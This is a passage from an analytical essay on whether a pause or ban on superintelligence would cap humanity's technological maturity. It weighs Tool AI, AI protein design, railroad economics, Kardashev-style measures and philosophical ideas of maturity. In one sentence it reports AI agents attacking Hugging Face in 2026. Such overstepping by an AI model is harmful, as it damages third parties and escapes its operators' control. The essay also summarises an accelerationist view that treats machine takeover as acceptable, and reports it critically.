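Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a ban of this sort in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to cap the computation that developers use to train and run AI, and to ban systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks.

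Aguirre calls everything short of that combination "Tool AI", provided that people can control it. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. A small language model is general but not very autonomous or intelligent. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is highly capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the three properties are more useful and more dangerous, so he would allow them with great care.

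In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre concludes that we "may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing what he calls full AGI (artificial general intelligence). People have barely begun to use the systems they have, and some of the most capable ones are narrow. He sees no need for an AI nuclear physicist, because human ones already exist and would do better work with better tools. Engineers could also combine several limited systems into one that is both general and capable, while people supervised how the parts worked together. Aguirre admits that immortality and a cure for all diseases would take longer, and he counts this as a real loss. If some great benefit turned out to require full AGI, people could wait until they knew how to build it safely.

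One objection is that human attention would become the bottleneck. Suppose AI tools did 90% of a scientist's work instantly, and the scientist did the other 10% at the old speed. Research would then go ten times faster, but even perfect tools couldn't make it go faster than that. A large number of autonomous digital scientists would have no such limit. This is a serious objection if one wants discoveries as soon as possible, but a tenfold acceleration is far from stagnation.

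The line would also be harder to draw now than when Aguirre wrote. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 already had a good deal of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments would have to withdraw or restrict systems that companies already use, or draw the line above them. If they froze models at today's level, scientists would keep tools more powerful than most of those Aguirre had in mind.

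### Proteins as a test case

Protein design offers some evidence of what those tools can do. Many drugs work by binding to particular targets in the body, so biologists want new proteins that do this, and specialised AI systems such as RFdiffusion were built to design them. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how OpenAI tried its general-purpose models at the same work in November 2026.

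In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them, using reasoning and code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped select the designs to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

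In the second experiment, the models redesigned existing antibodies and their smaller relatives, nanobodies. Of 182 new nanobody sequences, 128 (70%) bound to their targets, as did 179 of 272 antibody fragments (66%). OpenAI also ran a computer benchmark that required designs to reproduce a given structural feature. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

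The laboratory results matter more than the computer tests. In an earlier report on a specialised protein model, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI itself warned that computer tests of such models are often of limited value, because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice. In the laboratory, the general model needed help from specialised ones and probably still did worse than a good specialised system, which supports Aguirre. But it came close to matching a system that only designs proteins, and its successor may well do better than that system. The results therefore also support people who expect general systems to become the main source of discoveries.

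They don't show that anyone needs superintelligence for this work. GPT-6.2 already exists, and biologists could keep using it during a pause. The specialised systems could also improve, although a pause might slow them. While developing its earlier protein model, OpenAI found that performance improved predictably with model size and training data, as it does for language models. A strict cap on computation could therefore hold back specialised biology models as well as general AI.

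The benefits of better models of either kind still depend on laboratory work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics and physics to the need for physical experiments. AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) reports that Emilia Javorsky, who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, has questioned the promise that much smarter AI will cure cancer. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so one would expect its staff to doubt the benefits, but experiments and clinical trials do take time. Where they are the main delay, a pause in AI would forgo less than the models' own progress would suggest.

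### America without railroads

Economists have argued for sixty years about how to value a technology that many others depend on. Their best-known case is the American railroad, which historians once considered indispensable to the country's growth. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel tested this by imagining the United States of 1890 without railroads. He asked how much more it would have cost to move the same goods by river, canal and wagon, and called the extra cost the social saving.

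In a review essay, Lance Davis reports that Fogel put the saving from railroads at 0.6% of national output for farm products shipped from the Midwest to the East and South. Even if railroads had carried everything free, the saving would have been only 1.3%. For shipments within regions, Fogel estimated a loss of 2.1% without railroads, which brings the total to 2.7%. More canals and better roads would have reduced the loss within regions to about 1%. By Davis's account, Americans without railroads would have reached the income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March that year. Fogel's work also suggested that no other industry was likely to have mattered more.

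*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) reaches a very different answer using county records from the Census of Manufactures. It estimates that without railroads, American productivity in 1890 (the value of what the economy produced beyond the cost of producing it) would have been lower by an amount equal to 27% of national output. In a 2025 lecture, *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, Hornbeck adds that the loss would still have been 24% if Americans had built the extra canals that Fogel proposed.

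| Estimate for 1890 | What happens without railroads | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | People ship the same goods by other means | 2.7% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, fixed population | Production also moves between counties | 5.5%, in addition to Fogel's 2.7% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | Fewer people live in the country and it produces less | 27% |
| The same, with extra canals | Canals replace some of the lost transport | 24% |

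The estimates differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about the rest of the economy. Fogel assumed that businesses were already producing about the right amount. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that most counties produced too little, for reasons such as monopoly pricing and difficulty borrowing. In a typical county, another $100 of labour and materials would have yielded goods worth $120 to $133. If a railroad led a workshop there to spend another $1,000, the country gained at least $200, and none of this gain appears in the cost of freight. Without the railroad, the country would have lost that $200 as well as paying more for transport.

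The other reason is that the 27% figure assumes fewer people would have moved to America, and that those who did would have been as well off as they actually were. Most of the loss therefore comes from the country having fewer people, not from workers being poorer. Many of the missing immigrants would have stayed in Europe and worked there, so the combined loss of 8.2% with a fixed population is probably a better guide for humanity as a whole. If the economy without railroads had grown at 4% a year, roughly the American rate at the time, it would have made up an 8.2% loss in about two years and a 27% loss in about eight.

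Fogel's method could be applied to AI by adding up what it would cost to have people do the work that AI does, but this would probably greatly underestimate AI's value. Businesses do too little research, for example, because other people get most of the benefit from a discovery. If AI makes research cheap enough that companies do much more of it, the gain could be many times what they save on salaries. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railroad owners similarly captured only 7% of what their investment was worth to society.

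The dispute should caution both sides of the debate about a pause. Fogel's critics have shown that a technology can be worth far more than it would cost to replace it with a substitute. But railroads were about as pervasive as a technology could be in 1890, and on the largest estimate, their absence would have set the country back by less than a decade. Showing that humanity would never reach technological maturity without superintelligence requires a different kind of argument.

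### Speed and ceiling

A pause could slow a civilisation's progress, or it could lower the highest level of capability the civilisation can ever reach. An economy that grows by 2% a year multiplies its output by about 7.2 in a century. At 20% a year, it does so in about eleven years. If AI only accelerates growth, the slower civilisation reaches the same output about 89 years later, but it never catches up if some discoveries are impossible without superintelligence.

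The difference could go unnoticed for a very long time. Suppose, for illustration, that people could raise output to at most 50 times its present level without superintelligence, but to 1,000 times with it.

| Output compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 times | 100 | 11 |
| 50 times | 198 | 21 |
| 1,000 times | 349 | 38 |

A civilisation that had paused could grow at 2% for nearly two centuries before it reached the lower ceiling. Until then, its growth might look exactly like that of a civilisation with no such limit. Decades of healthy growth after a pause would therefore refute the fear of immediate stagnation but provide little evidence about the ceiling.

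In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit without AGI by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it. Asteroids are therefore a poor example of a problem that needs AGI, though *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as once saying that if people don't make AGI go well they can "wait for the asteroid to hit". Reversing ageing or travelling between stars may be much harder, but even extremely hard problems can be within reach of people who have several thousand years and good tools.

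A better argument for a ceiling starts from the supply of researchers. Many demographers expect the world's population to begin falling before the end of this century. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year for ever, all future research would add up to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

years' worth at today's pace. Any discovery that needed 150 years' worth would never happen, even though nothing about it was beyond human understanding. In this case a loss of speed becomes a loss of height. But the argument assumes that each researcher's output stays the same. If better tools raised it by a little over 1% a year, total research effort would grow instead of shrinking, and the limit would disappear. Tool AI might be enough for that, and so might a birth rate that recovered.

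Human researchers could also become more intelligent. The genetically engineered people whom Yudkowsky and Soares hope for could presumably work on medicine or spaceflight too. Intelligence is partly heritable, and many genes each have a small effect on it, so parents might eventually select or edit embryos for it. This route is slow, because a child conceived today will not run a laboratory for about thirty years. It may also be unsafe. *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* lists human biological enhancement, alongside computing and robotics, as work that could produce intelligent beings whose nature we cannot know until they exist. A ban on superintelligence would still leave this route to technological maturity open.

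The limits of human minds could impose a stronger kind of ceiling, because some theories may be too complicated for any person to discover, however much time they have. Cockburn and colleagues cite researchers who hope machine learning will "learn to read the genome" in ways that human perception and cognition cannot. People could not do this unaided in any length of time, just as nobody could have seen bacteria by looking harder, but in both cases the remedy is an instrument. To show that a civilisation that keeps its tools faces a ceiling, one would have to identify a discovery that people and narrow AI could never make, even together.

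Nobody has found a discovery that only a superintelligence could make, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they had. People with tools who fail at a problem for twenty years might still solve it in the next two hundred. But a single success by another route is enough to show that a particular discovery didn't need superintelligence. The evidence will therefore tend to favour the speed hypothesis more than it should.

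Researchers could learn something, though, by giving the same problem to scientists with specialised tools and to an autonomous general system, and varying how long each has. If the scientists reached the same results after ten times as long, the general system's advantage would be speed. If their progress levelled off well below the system's and extra years barely helped, that would be some evidence of a ceiling on what scientists can achieve with specialised tools. In protein design, researchers would track laboratory success over several years, especially on targets where every specialised method had failed.

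A long pause would itself be an experiment of this sort. Models would stay the same while scientists kept using them, so people could see whether discoveries continued or dwindled. Anthropic's six-week delay is much too short for this, and even a ten-year pause might mostly measure how long people take to make full use of existing models. If discoveries dwindled after that, it would be a reason both to suspect a ceiling and to end the pause.

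## How have civilisations been measured by their power?

Maturity depends on whether a pause would slow discovery or cap it only if maturity depends on capability. Anyone who holds that view needs a way to measure a civilisation's capability. Scholars have proposed measures since the 1940s, many based on energy. Most of these scholars were trying to answer other questions, such as how cultures change or which aliens we could detect.

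### Energy per person

The American anthropologist Leslie White proposed a law of cultural evolution in his paper "Energy and the Evolution of Culture" (1943). It holds that culture advances as people harness more energy per head each year, or as they put that energy to work more efficiently. White later condensed the law to

*E* × *T* → *C*,

where *E* is the energy harnessed per person per year, *T* is the efficiency of the tools that use it, and *C* is the degree of cultural development. Suppose one village replaces its open fires with stoves that deliver twice as much useful heat from the same wood, while another keeps its open fires and burns twice as much wood. On White's law, both have advanced equally.

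In *The Evolution of Culture* (1959), White applied the idea to a vast span of history and treated a society's ability to harness energy as an indicator of its progress. But *E* is an average, so it can rise while most people gain nothing. Energy also counts the same in the formula whether it heats homes or powers bombers.

A civilisation that declined to build superintelligence could keep advancing by the standard of White's law, because its engineers could go on improving solar panels and motors. If superintelligence would improve them faster, that civilisation would score lower at any given date than one that had built it. But the law can rank two civilisations without establishing whether either is mature, because it sets no threshold for maturity. A defender of the capability view would have to add one from somewhere else.

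### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev did set thresholds, though for a different purpose. In 1964 he was studying whether radio astronomers could detect signals from other civilisations. As Space.com's *The Kardashev scale* explains, his five-page paper is mainly a calculation of how powerful a signal would have to be for the receivers of the time to pick it up. He sorted the possible senders into three types by the power available to them:

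- Type I uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, which was what humanity used in 1964.
- Type II uses about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of its own star.
- Type III uses about 4 × 10³⁷ watts, the output of its own galaxy.

If power use grew by 1% a year, Kardashev calculated, humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800.

The astronomer Carl Sagan revised the scale in 1973. He wanted decimals, because the gaps between the types were enormous, and he moved Type 1.0 up to 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity had been Type I by definition, and Sagan's change demoted it to about 0.7. He gave no reason for choosing 10¹⁶. Sunlight delivers about 17 times that much power to the Earth, so the threshold is only loosely planetary. His examples imply a formula that people usually credit to him, although it doesn't appear in his book:

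*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10,

where *P* is the civilisation's power use in watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so *K* is (13.3 − 6) / 10, or 0.73.

| | Power (watts) | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 1800 | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.58 |
| Humanity in 1900 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 0.61 |
| Humanity in 2000 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 0.71 |
| Humanity now | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Planetary threshold | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 |
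| Stellar threshold | 10²⁶ | 2.00 |
| Galactic threshold | 10³⁶ | 3.00 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, raising *K* by 0.1 requires a tenfold increase in power. Doubling the world's energy use would add only 0.03. Power use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, which raised humanity's *K* by 0.15. To reach 1.0, people would have to use 500 times as much power as they do now.

A pause would therefore look trivial on this scale at first. If output grows at the rates used earlier, 2% a year without improving AI and 20% with it, and energy use grows as fast as output, then after ten years the civilisation that paused would score 0.74 and the other 0.81. The gap matters more over a longer period, since the faster civilisation would reach 1.0 in about 34 years and the slower one in about 314. But *K* measures only present power use, so it cannot show whether the slower civilisation would ever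 get there.

Kardashev's scale also leaves out efficiency, which White had included. Efficiency matters greatly in interstellar communication, Kardashev's own subject. To broadcast in every direction so that a listener 1,000 light years away could hear, a civilisation would need around 10¹⁵ watts, or fifty times all the power humanity uses. If it knew where the listener was and both had 300-metre antennas, it would need only about 10⁷ watts, a hundred-millionth as much, but this improvement would not raise its Kardashev score. If superintelligence mainly helped people do more with less energy, a civilisation that built it might even score lower than one that had not.

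Sagan saw that power was not enough to describe a civilisation and proposed adding a letter for the information it stores, starting with A for a million bits and going up a letter for every tenfold increase. He rated the Earth of 1973 as 0.7 H. Astrobiologists have since proposed alternatives that do not rank civilisations higher for using more energy. The original scale has an obvious problem as a measure of maturity, because Bostrom's world of unconscious machines could score 2.0 by surrounding its star with solar collectors.

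### Cities, armies and information

In *Social Development* (2010), the historian Ian Morris built a broader index to help explain why Western countries came to dominate the world. He expanded the work into a book, *The Measure of Civilization*, in 2013. He defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done, which is very close to capability. He compares the most developed part of the West with the most developed part of the East at intervals from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE, scoring each on energy capture, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology.

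Each trait is worth 250 points, which go to whichever region scored highest on it in 2000. Every other score is proportional:

points = 250 × (the region's value) / (the highest value in 2000).

For example, Americans in 2000 each used about 230,000 kilocalories of energy a day, including food, fuel and raw materials, which earned the West 250 points. People in Japan used 104,000, so the East got 250 × 104,000 / 230,000, or about 113. Hunter-gatherers at the end of the Ice Age used about 4,000, worth a little over 4 points. Morris measures organisation by the size of the largest city. He measures information technology by combining how many people can read, write and calculate with the speed and reach of their communication technology.

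| Trait | West, 2000 | East, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 250 | 113 |
| Organisation | 156 | 250 |
| War-making capacity | 250 | 12.5 |
| Information technology | 250 | 189 |
| Total | 906 | 565 |

War-making accounts for about 70% of the West's lead. Morris calls war-making indispensable because societies compete for energy and must be able to attack and defend. His formal definition of social development includes communities' ability to extend their power at the expense of others and to resist others who try the same. Gunboats, for example, help explain why Britain could force its terms on China in the nineteenth century.

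It is much less clear that weapons belong in a measure of maturity. If the United States had scrapped its armed forces in 2000, the West would have lost more than a quarter of its points, whatever the reason for disarming. If East and West both double their firepower, both gain points, though neither is more able to defeat the other and a war between them would be worse. The index also counts only the forces a society has, so a country that could easily make nuclear weapons but chooses not to gets no credit for either the ability or the restraint.

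Morris would not be troubled by this, because he insists that his scores don't show how morally good a society is. He writes that modern Japan is more developed than medieval Japan, but that this implies nothing about whether its people are wiser or happier. His method also makes it hard to include anything like wisdom. He requires that a trait not depend on the values of one culture, that evidence for it survive over thousands of years, and that experts more or less agree on what the evidence shows. He rejects the quality of art and literature because it fails the first test. Wisdom would probably fail all three, so its absence from the index is no evidence that it doesn't matter.

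For most of the period, Morris would have found much the same history using energy alone. By that measure, the West still leads for about 90% of the time since the late Ice Age, and the East still overtakes it between roughly 550 and 1750. The exception is the twentieth century, when energy use per person in the leading region rose about two and a half times on his figures, while the largest city grew fourfold, war-making capacity fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold. New technology had let people do much more with each unit of energy, which is consistent with White's *T*.

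The energy record also contains the best historical example of a ceiling. Around 100 CE, people in the richest region of the Roman Empire used about 31,000 kilocalories a day each. Song dynasty China came close to that level about a thousand years later, and its energy use then stopped rising too. According to Morris, agrarian empires could not get past this limit for nearly 2,000 years, until British entrepreneurs in the eighteenth century learned to turn heat from burning coal into motion. Someone who thinks superintelligence is essential to technological maturity could compare it to the steam engine, as the one invention that lifts a limit on all the others. The comparison shows that such limits can exist and last a very long time, but it doesn't show that we are near one, and people got past the old limit without superintelligence.

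Morris set no upper limit on the score, and he saw good reason to expect both East and West to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. A civilisation that declined to build superintelligence might fall well short of that and still triple its score. But the index could also make the gap between a world with superintelligence and one without it look enormous. Suppose that by 2100 information technology improved another eightyfold in the first world and only doubled in the second, while the other three traits stayed at 250 points each. The first would score 20,750 and the second 1,250, though their people would use the same amount of energy, live in cities of the same size and have equally powerful armies. The whole difference would come from information technology, whose weight Morris fixed by reference to the year 2000.

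### The complexity of past societies

The *Seshat: Global History Databank*, which the complexity scientist Peter Turchin helped to found, collects historical and archaeological data on polities, meaning independent political units ranging from self-governing villages to empires. Turchin and colleagues explain in *Rise of the war machines* (2021) that the databank's researchers sample places instead of picking famous states. Each place is an area of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres with natural boundaries, such as a river basin, and the researchers record the polities that occupied it over time.

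In a 2018 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Turchin and colleagues used these data to ask whether social complexity is one thing or several. They grouped 51 variables, covering 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years, into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single line along which the data varied most. That line captured about 77% of the variation in the nine characteristics. In other words, a society with a large population usually also had officials, roads and written records, so one number could summarise most of the differences between societies.

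This is probably the best evidence that something like a general level of development exists. But Turchin and colleagues chose all nine characteristics because scholars already associated them with complexity. The result shows that these characteristics go together, but not whether justice, restraint or good judgement go with them. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, tested one such connection in 73 societies using separate data. Larger, more centralised societies with more levels of government were not clearly more or less likely to kill enemies indiscriminately. A sample of 73 could miss a modest effect, but the finding does not support the hope that societies with high complexity scores behave more decently.

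Other work complicates the idea that societies developed along a single scale. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, analysed 271 societies from a version of the Seshat data and found two broad types containing five smaller clusters. This is compatible with a single scale, since points on a line can cluster, but it suggests that societies did not advance along it evenly. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020) found that polities tended first to grow in size, then to improve their writing, record-keeping and money, and only then to grow much further. Better ways of handling information seem to have allowed larger societies to hold together, so AI could plausibly have a similar effect, though superintelligence would be a far greater change than better record-keeping.

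These studies are less independent than they may appear. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. An error in how Seshat's researchers record a society could therefore affect most of the field.

Complexity can fall as well as rise, but *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (2021) found that increases were more common, which is consistent with some persistent force driving it up. In a 2022 paper in *Science Advances*, Turchin and colleagues tried to identify that force by testing 17 possible causes. The best-supported explanation combined more productive agriculture with new military technology, especially the iron weapons and cavalry that spread in the first millennium BCE. A society whose neighbours had cavalry risked conquest unless it raised a larger army,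 which required more taxes and more officials.

Morris's index counts military technology as part of development, whereas Turchin treats it as one cause of complexity. If Turchin is right, the historical rise in complexity came partly from complex societies defeating or absorbing simpler ones. That would explain why complex societies spread, but it is no reason to think they were more mature.

The finding does raise a practical problem for restraint by a single country. According to *Rise of the war machines*, the main influences on military technology were world population, contact between regions, and earlier advances such as ironworking and horse riding. The size and government of individual states played no major part. A kingdom that refused to use cavalry would hardly have delayed its spread, and might not have survived. An international AI pause would avoid this problem if it held.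 Advanced chips, which very few companies can make, may also be easier for governments to monitor than horses would have been for ancient rulers.

A civilisation that gave up superintelligence would lose very little on a scale like Seshat's. Many of its variables record only whether a society has something, such as roads, courts or a written script, and every large modern country has nearly all of them. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation* (2025) uses a simpler measure, counting levels of government above the local community and treating three or more as a state. A country could gain superintelligence without changing its score on that measure. Researchers designed these measures to separate villages from empires, so they are not evidence that superintelligence is unimportant. But they are examples of how capability can mean having enough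 organisation to run a large society, a standard humanity met long ago.

### Energy as a goal

Some people in the AI debate treat energy use as something to maximise. The effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, set out this view in "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), which the physicist Guillaume Verdon co-wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. It urges people to lean into a "thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations", which would be better at extracting energy from the universe and using it. It also declares no particular allegiance to biological life, so on this view a machine takeover would not necessarily be a failure.

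Accelerationists argue that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, so we should help such systems grow. Even if the premise is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A wildfire is very good at releasing energy, but that isn't a reason to help it spread. If the tendency were irresistible, accelerationists would also have no reason to oppose a pause, because it would fail anyway. They can make the much better argument that more energy has usually meant longer and more comfortable lives, but then energy is valuable because of what people do with it.

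In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen proposes raising everyone to the energy use of Americans and then multiplying it by 1,000. On Morris's figures, an American uses energy at an average rate of about 11 kilowatts. If eight billion people each used 1,000 times that, the total would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, or half the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and humanity would score about 1.1 on the Kardashev scale. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. Releasing it on Earth would make the planet unbearably hot, so most of the growth would have to happen in space.

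Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X in 2025 that once you understand the Kardashev scale, it becomes obvious that nearly all energy will be solar. When SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, he announced a plan for a million satellites to serve as data centres in orbit, calling it "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". He estimated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year could add 100 gigawatts of computing power annually. That would raise humanity's Kardashev score by only about 0.0002 in the first year.

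For Musk, AI is one of the main reasons to capture so much energy, and he hopes the satellites will help "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". His aim differs from the accelerationists', since unconscious machines surrounding a star would satisfy the Kardashev scale without achieving what he wants. His goal doesn't rule out a pause, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for one of six months. At 2% growth a year, humanity would need nearly 1,500 years to reach the stellar threshold, so a six-month delay would barely change when it got there.

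## What could maturity mean besides power?

A civilisation could score highly on any scale of energy, military power or information while its people obeyed orders without question, treated one another cruelly or came close to destroying themselves. Many writers have therefore looked for other marks of an advanced civilisation. Only some of them discuss "maturity", while others discuss how a civilisation grows or what makes a society civilised, but each offers a criterion that someone who holds the broad view could adopt.

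### Self-direction

In his 1784 essay "An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?", the German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the classic definition of immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. It is self-incurred when people have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it, and Kant defines enlightenment as leaving this condition. His examples of immaturity include a reader who relies on a book instead of thinking and a patient who lets a doctor choose his diet.

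Kant thought a whole public could emerge from immaturity more easily than a single person could, because a few people will always think for themselves and spread the habit. They need only the freedom to make public use of their reason, which for Kant meant addressing readers as a scholar. An army officer must obey an order while on duty, but he may later publish his criticisms of it. Kant thought progress would be slow and that revolutions wouldn't speed it up, because they replace old prejudices with new ones. He said that his contemporaries lived in an age of enlightenment but not yet in an enlightened age.

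Kant also asked whether one generation may fix its beliefs for the next. He argued that if a body of clergymen swore to uphold the same doctrines for ever, the contract would be void, whoever ratified it, because no age may prevent the next from extending and correcting its knowledge. But he allowed that a people could accept a fixed arrangement for a short period while waiting for something better, provided that everyone remained free to criticise it in print. His example is a creed, so the argument is about what people may believe and publish and does not cover what they may build.

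One objection is that Kant blames the victims. He admits that self-appointed guardians frighten people away from thinking for themselves, and that a person may be unable to do so because nobody ever let him try. He adds that the guardians have persuaded most of mankind, including all women, that maturity is dangerous. Prussian law and custom at the time gave fathers and husbands authority over most women, so it is odd to call their immaturity self-incurred. In a letter that December, Kant's friend Johann Georg Hamann blamed the guardians.

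Kant could drop the word "self-incurred" and keep the rest of his definition, but his politics raise a harder problem. He praises Frederick the Great of Prussia as a ruler who can safely let his subjects argue about anything, as long as they obey. He even suggests that less civil freedom can leave more room for freedom of thought. A people could therefore be mature in Kant's sense and still have no say in what its government does, even if its king led it into a ruinous war that every scholar in the country had condemned.

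The British historian Arnold Toynbee looked for self-direction in whole civilisations. In *A Study of History*, published in twelve volumes between 1934 and 1961, he first rejects two more obvious signs of growth, one of which is conquest. The ancient Chinese states expanded most during and after a long period of war among themselves, when he thinks their civilisation was already breaking down.

The other is command over nature. Toynbee collects cases in which technique improved while a civilisation declined. Greek and Roman armies became steadily more effective, but each major improvement, from the Spartan phalanx to the Roman legion, came out of a disastrous war. Greek landowners in Sicily raised farm output by organising slaves on large plantations, but when the system spread to southern Italy, it ruined the free peasants and filled Rome with the poor. In other cases technique stayed the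 same while everything else changed. Western Europeans inherited ironworking, the Latin alphabet and Greek mathematics from a Roman society that had collapsed.

Toynbee also explains why scholars overrate tools. Archaeologists name the ages of prehistory after stone, bronze and iron because tools survive in the ground. Institutions and ideas matter more to the people who live by them, but they leave nothing to dig up. The same warning applies to Morris's index, since his rule about surviving evidence favours whatever lasts.

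Toynbee's own criterion for growth is progress towards self-determination. When a society successfully meets a challenge from outside, such as an invasion or a shortage of land, its response creates a new problem within the society. As a civilisation grows, more and more of its challenges are of its own making. For example, Western Europeans developed feudalism partly to repel the Vikings, and then had to deal with the class divisions it created. Similarly, road travellers once struggled to complete a journey at all. Motor vehicles solved that problem but made collisions the main danger, so the new challenge was how drivers treat one another. On this account, technology matters because it keeps creating new challenges, but a society grows by meeting them.

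The weak point in Toynbee's account is how to tell when a society has met its challenges. Before offering any criterion of growth, he says it "cannot be doubted" that the Maya, who never worked metal, achieved a much finer civilisation than the metalworking societies that followed them. Some of his evidence that technique does not track growth depends on judgments like this. His criterion can't be used to make these judgments, because by his own account Greek and Roman society also faced mostly internal challenges during its decline, and it declined because it failed to meet them. A growing society must therefore meet its challenges, and a separate standard is needed to judge whether it has.

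E-International Relations' *Clashing Civilizations* reports that by 1993 scholars had long treated Toynbee's work as little more than a curiosity. But his negative argument is still useful. Accepting the example of the plantations requires agreeing only that a society can become worse while growing more productive.

### Ethical conduct

Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and physician who ran a hospital in what is now Gabon, thought the missing standard was ethical. He worked out much of his philosophy of civilisation there during the First World War, which he saw as a symptom of a collapse that had begun decades earlier. In the first part of this work, *The Decay and the Restoration of Civilization* (1923), he defines civilisation as material and spiritual progress, in which reason gains control over the forces of nature and also over human dispositions, so that people act for the good of everyone.

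Schweitzer regards only the second of these as essential, because power over nature can help or harm. Machines make it easier to survive, but nations can also use them against each other in a struggle far more terrible than any in a state of nature. He compares his contemporaries to boys who race down a hill on a toboggan without asking whether they can steer round the next bend. Like Kant, he wants people to think for themselves. He complains that modern people take their moral judgements from their nation or party, and learn to excuse cruelty they would otherwise condemn.

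Schweitzer calls material progress "not of the essential at all", yet the first thing he asks of civilisation is an easier struggle for existence, and he wants this partly for its own sake. If decent living conditions matter in themselves, a kind but starving society lacks something. He also predicts that civilisation collapses without an ethical foundation, but Roman society held slaves for many centuries before it fell. His criterion doesn't depend on this prediction, because a society could last and still be barely civilised by his standard.

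Mohandas Gandhi went further and treated the refusal of machinery as an achievement. His book "Hind Swaraj" (1909) is a dialogue between a sceptical Reader and an Editor who gives Gandhi's views. In the chapter *What is true civilization?*, the Editor defines civilisation as "that mode of conduct which points out to man the path of duty", and says that doing one's duty means mastering one's mind and passions.

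Gandhi argues that desires grow as people satisfy them, so more wealth does not bring contentment. He says India's ancestors saw this and could have invented machinery, but knew that people who set their hearts on such things would become slaves to them and lose their moral strength. In his account, they deliberately chose to do only what they could with their hands and feet, so Indians kept the same kind of plough for thousands of years and lived in small villages. In another passage, reprinted in *Industrialize – and Perish!*, he says that railways and hospitals are no test of a high civilisation, but adds that he is not trying to destroy all machinery.

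The Reader objects that India also has child widows, mothers of twelve and girls whom religion has led into prostitution. Gandhi replies that these are defects, which persist in spite of Indian civilisation and which nobody mistakes for it, whereas he condemns the West for things its admirers praise. The distinction is real, but he applies it inconsistently, because he judges India by its ideals while counting some of the West's failings against it. For example, his list of the evils of modern civilisation includes workers risking their lives in dangerous jobs to enrich millionaires, which few admirers of the West would praise.

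Gandhi also offers no evidence that anyone deliberated about machinery and turned it down. The most serious objection came from B. R. Ambedkar, who led the campaign against untouchability and later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. In "What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables" (1945), Ambedkar argued that people need machines to escape drudgery and gain the leisure that culture requires. If he was right, the moral life Gandhi wanted requires some level of capability, at least for those who would otherwise do the heaviest work.

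### Wisdom matched to power

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who revised the Kardashev scale, also popularised the idea that humanity is going through a "technological adolescence". It begins when a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself, and the danger is that its power has grown faster than its wisdom. In "Cosmos" (1980), he used this idea to estimate how many civilisations share our galaxy. He supposed that technical civilisations had arisen on about a billion planets. If nearly all of them destroyed themselves within decades, only about ten would exist at any one time. But if one in a hundred survived adolescence and then lasted as long as its planet, there would be

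1,000,000,000 × 1/100 = 10,000,000.

For Sagan, then, maturity is a threshold that a civilisation either crosses or doesn't. But survival is poor evidence of wisdom. If half of all civilisations were wise and had a 90% chance of surviving adolescence, and the other half were foolish and had a 50% chance, more than a third of the survivors would be foolish civilisations that got lucky.

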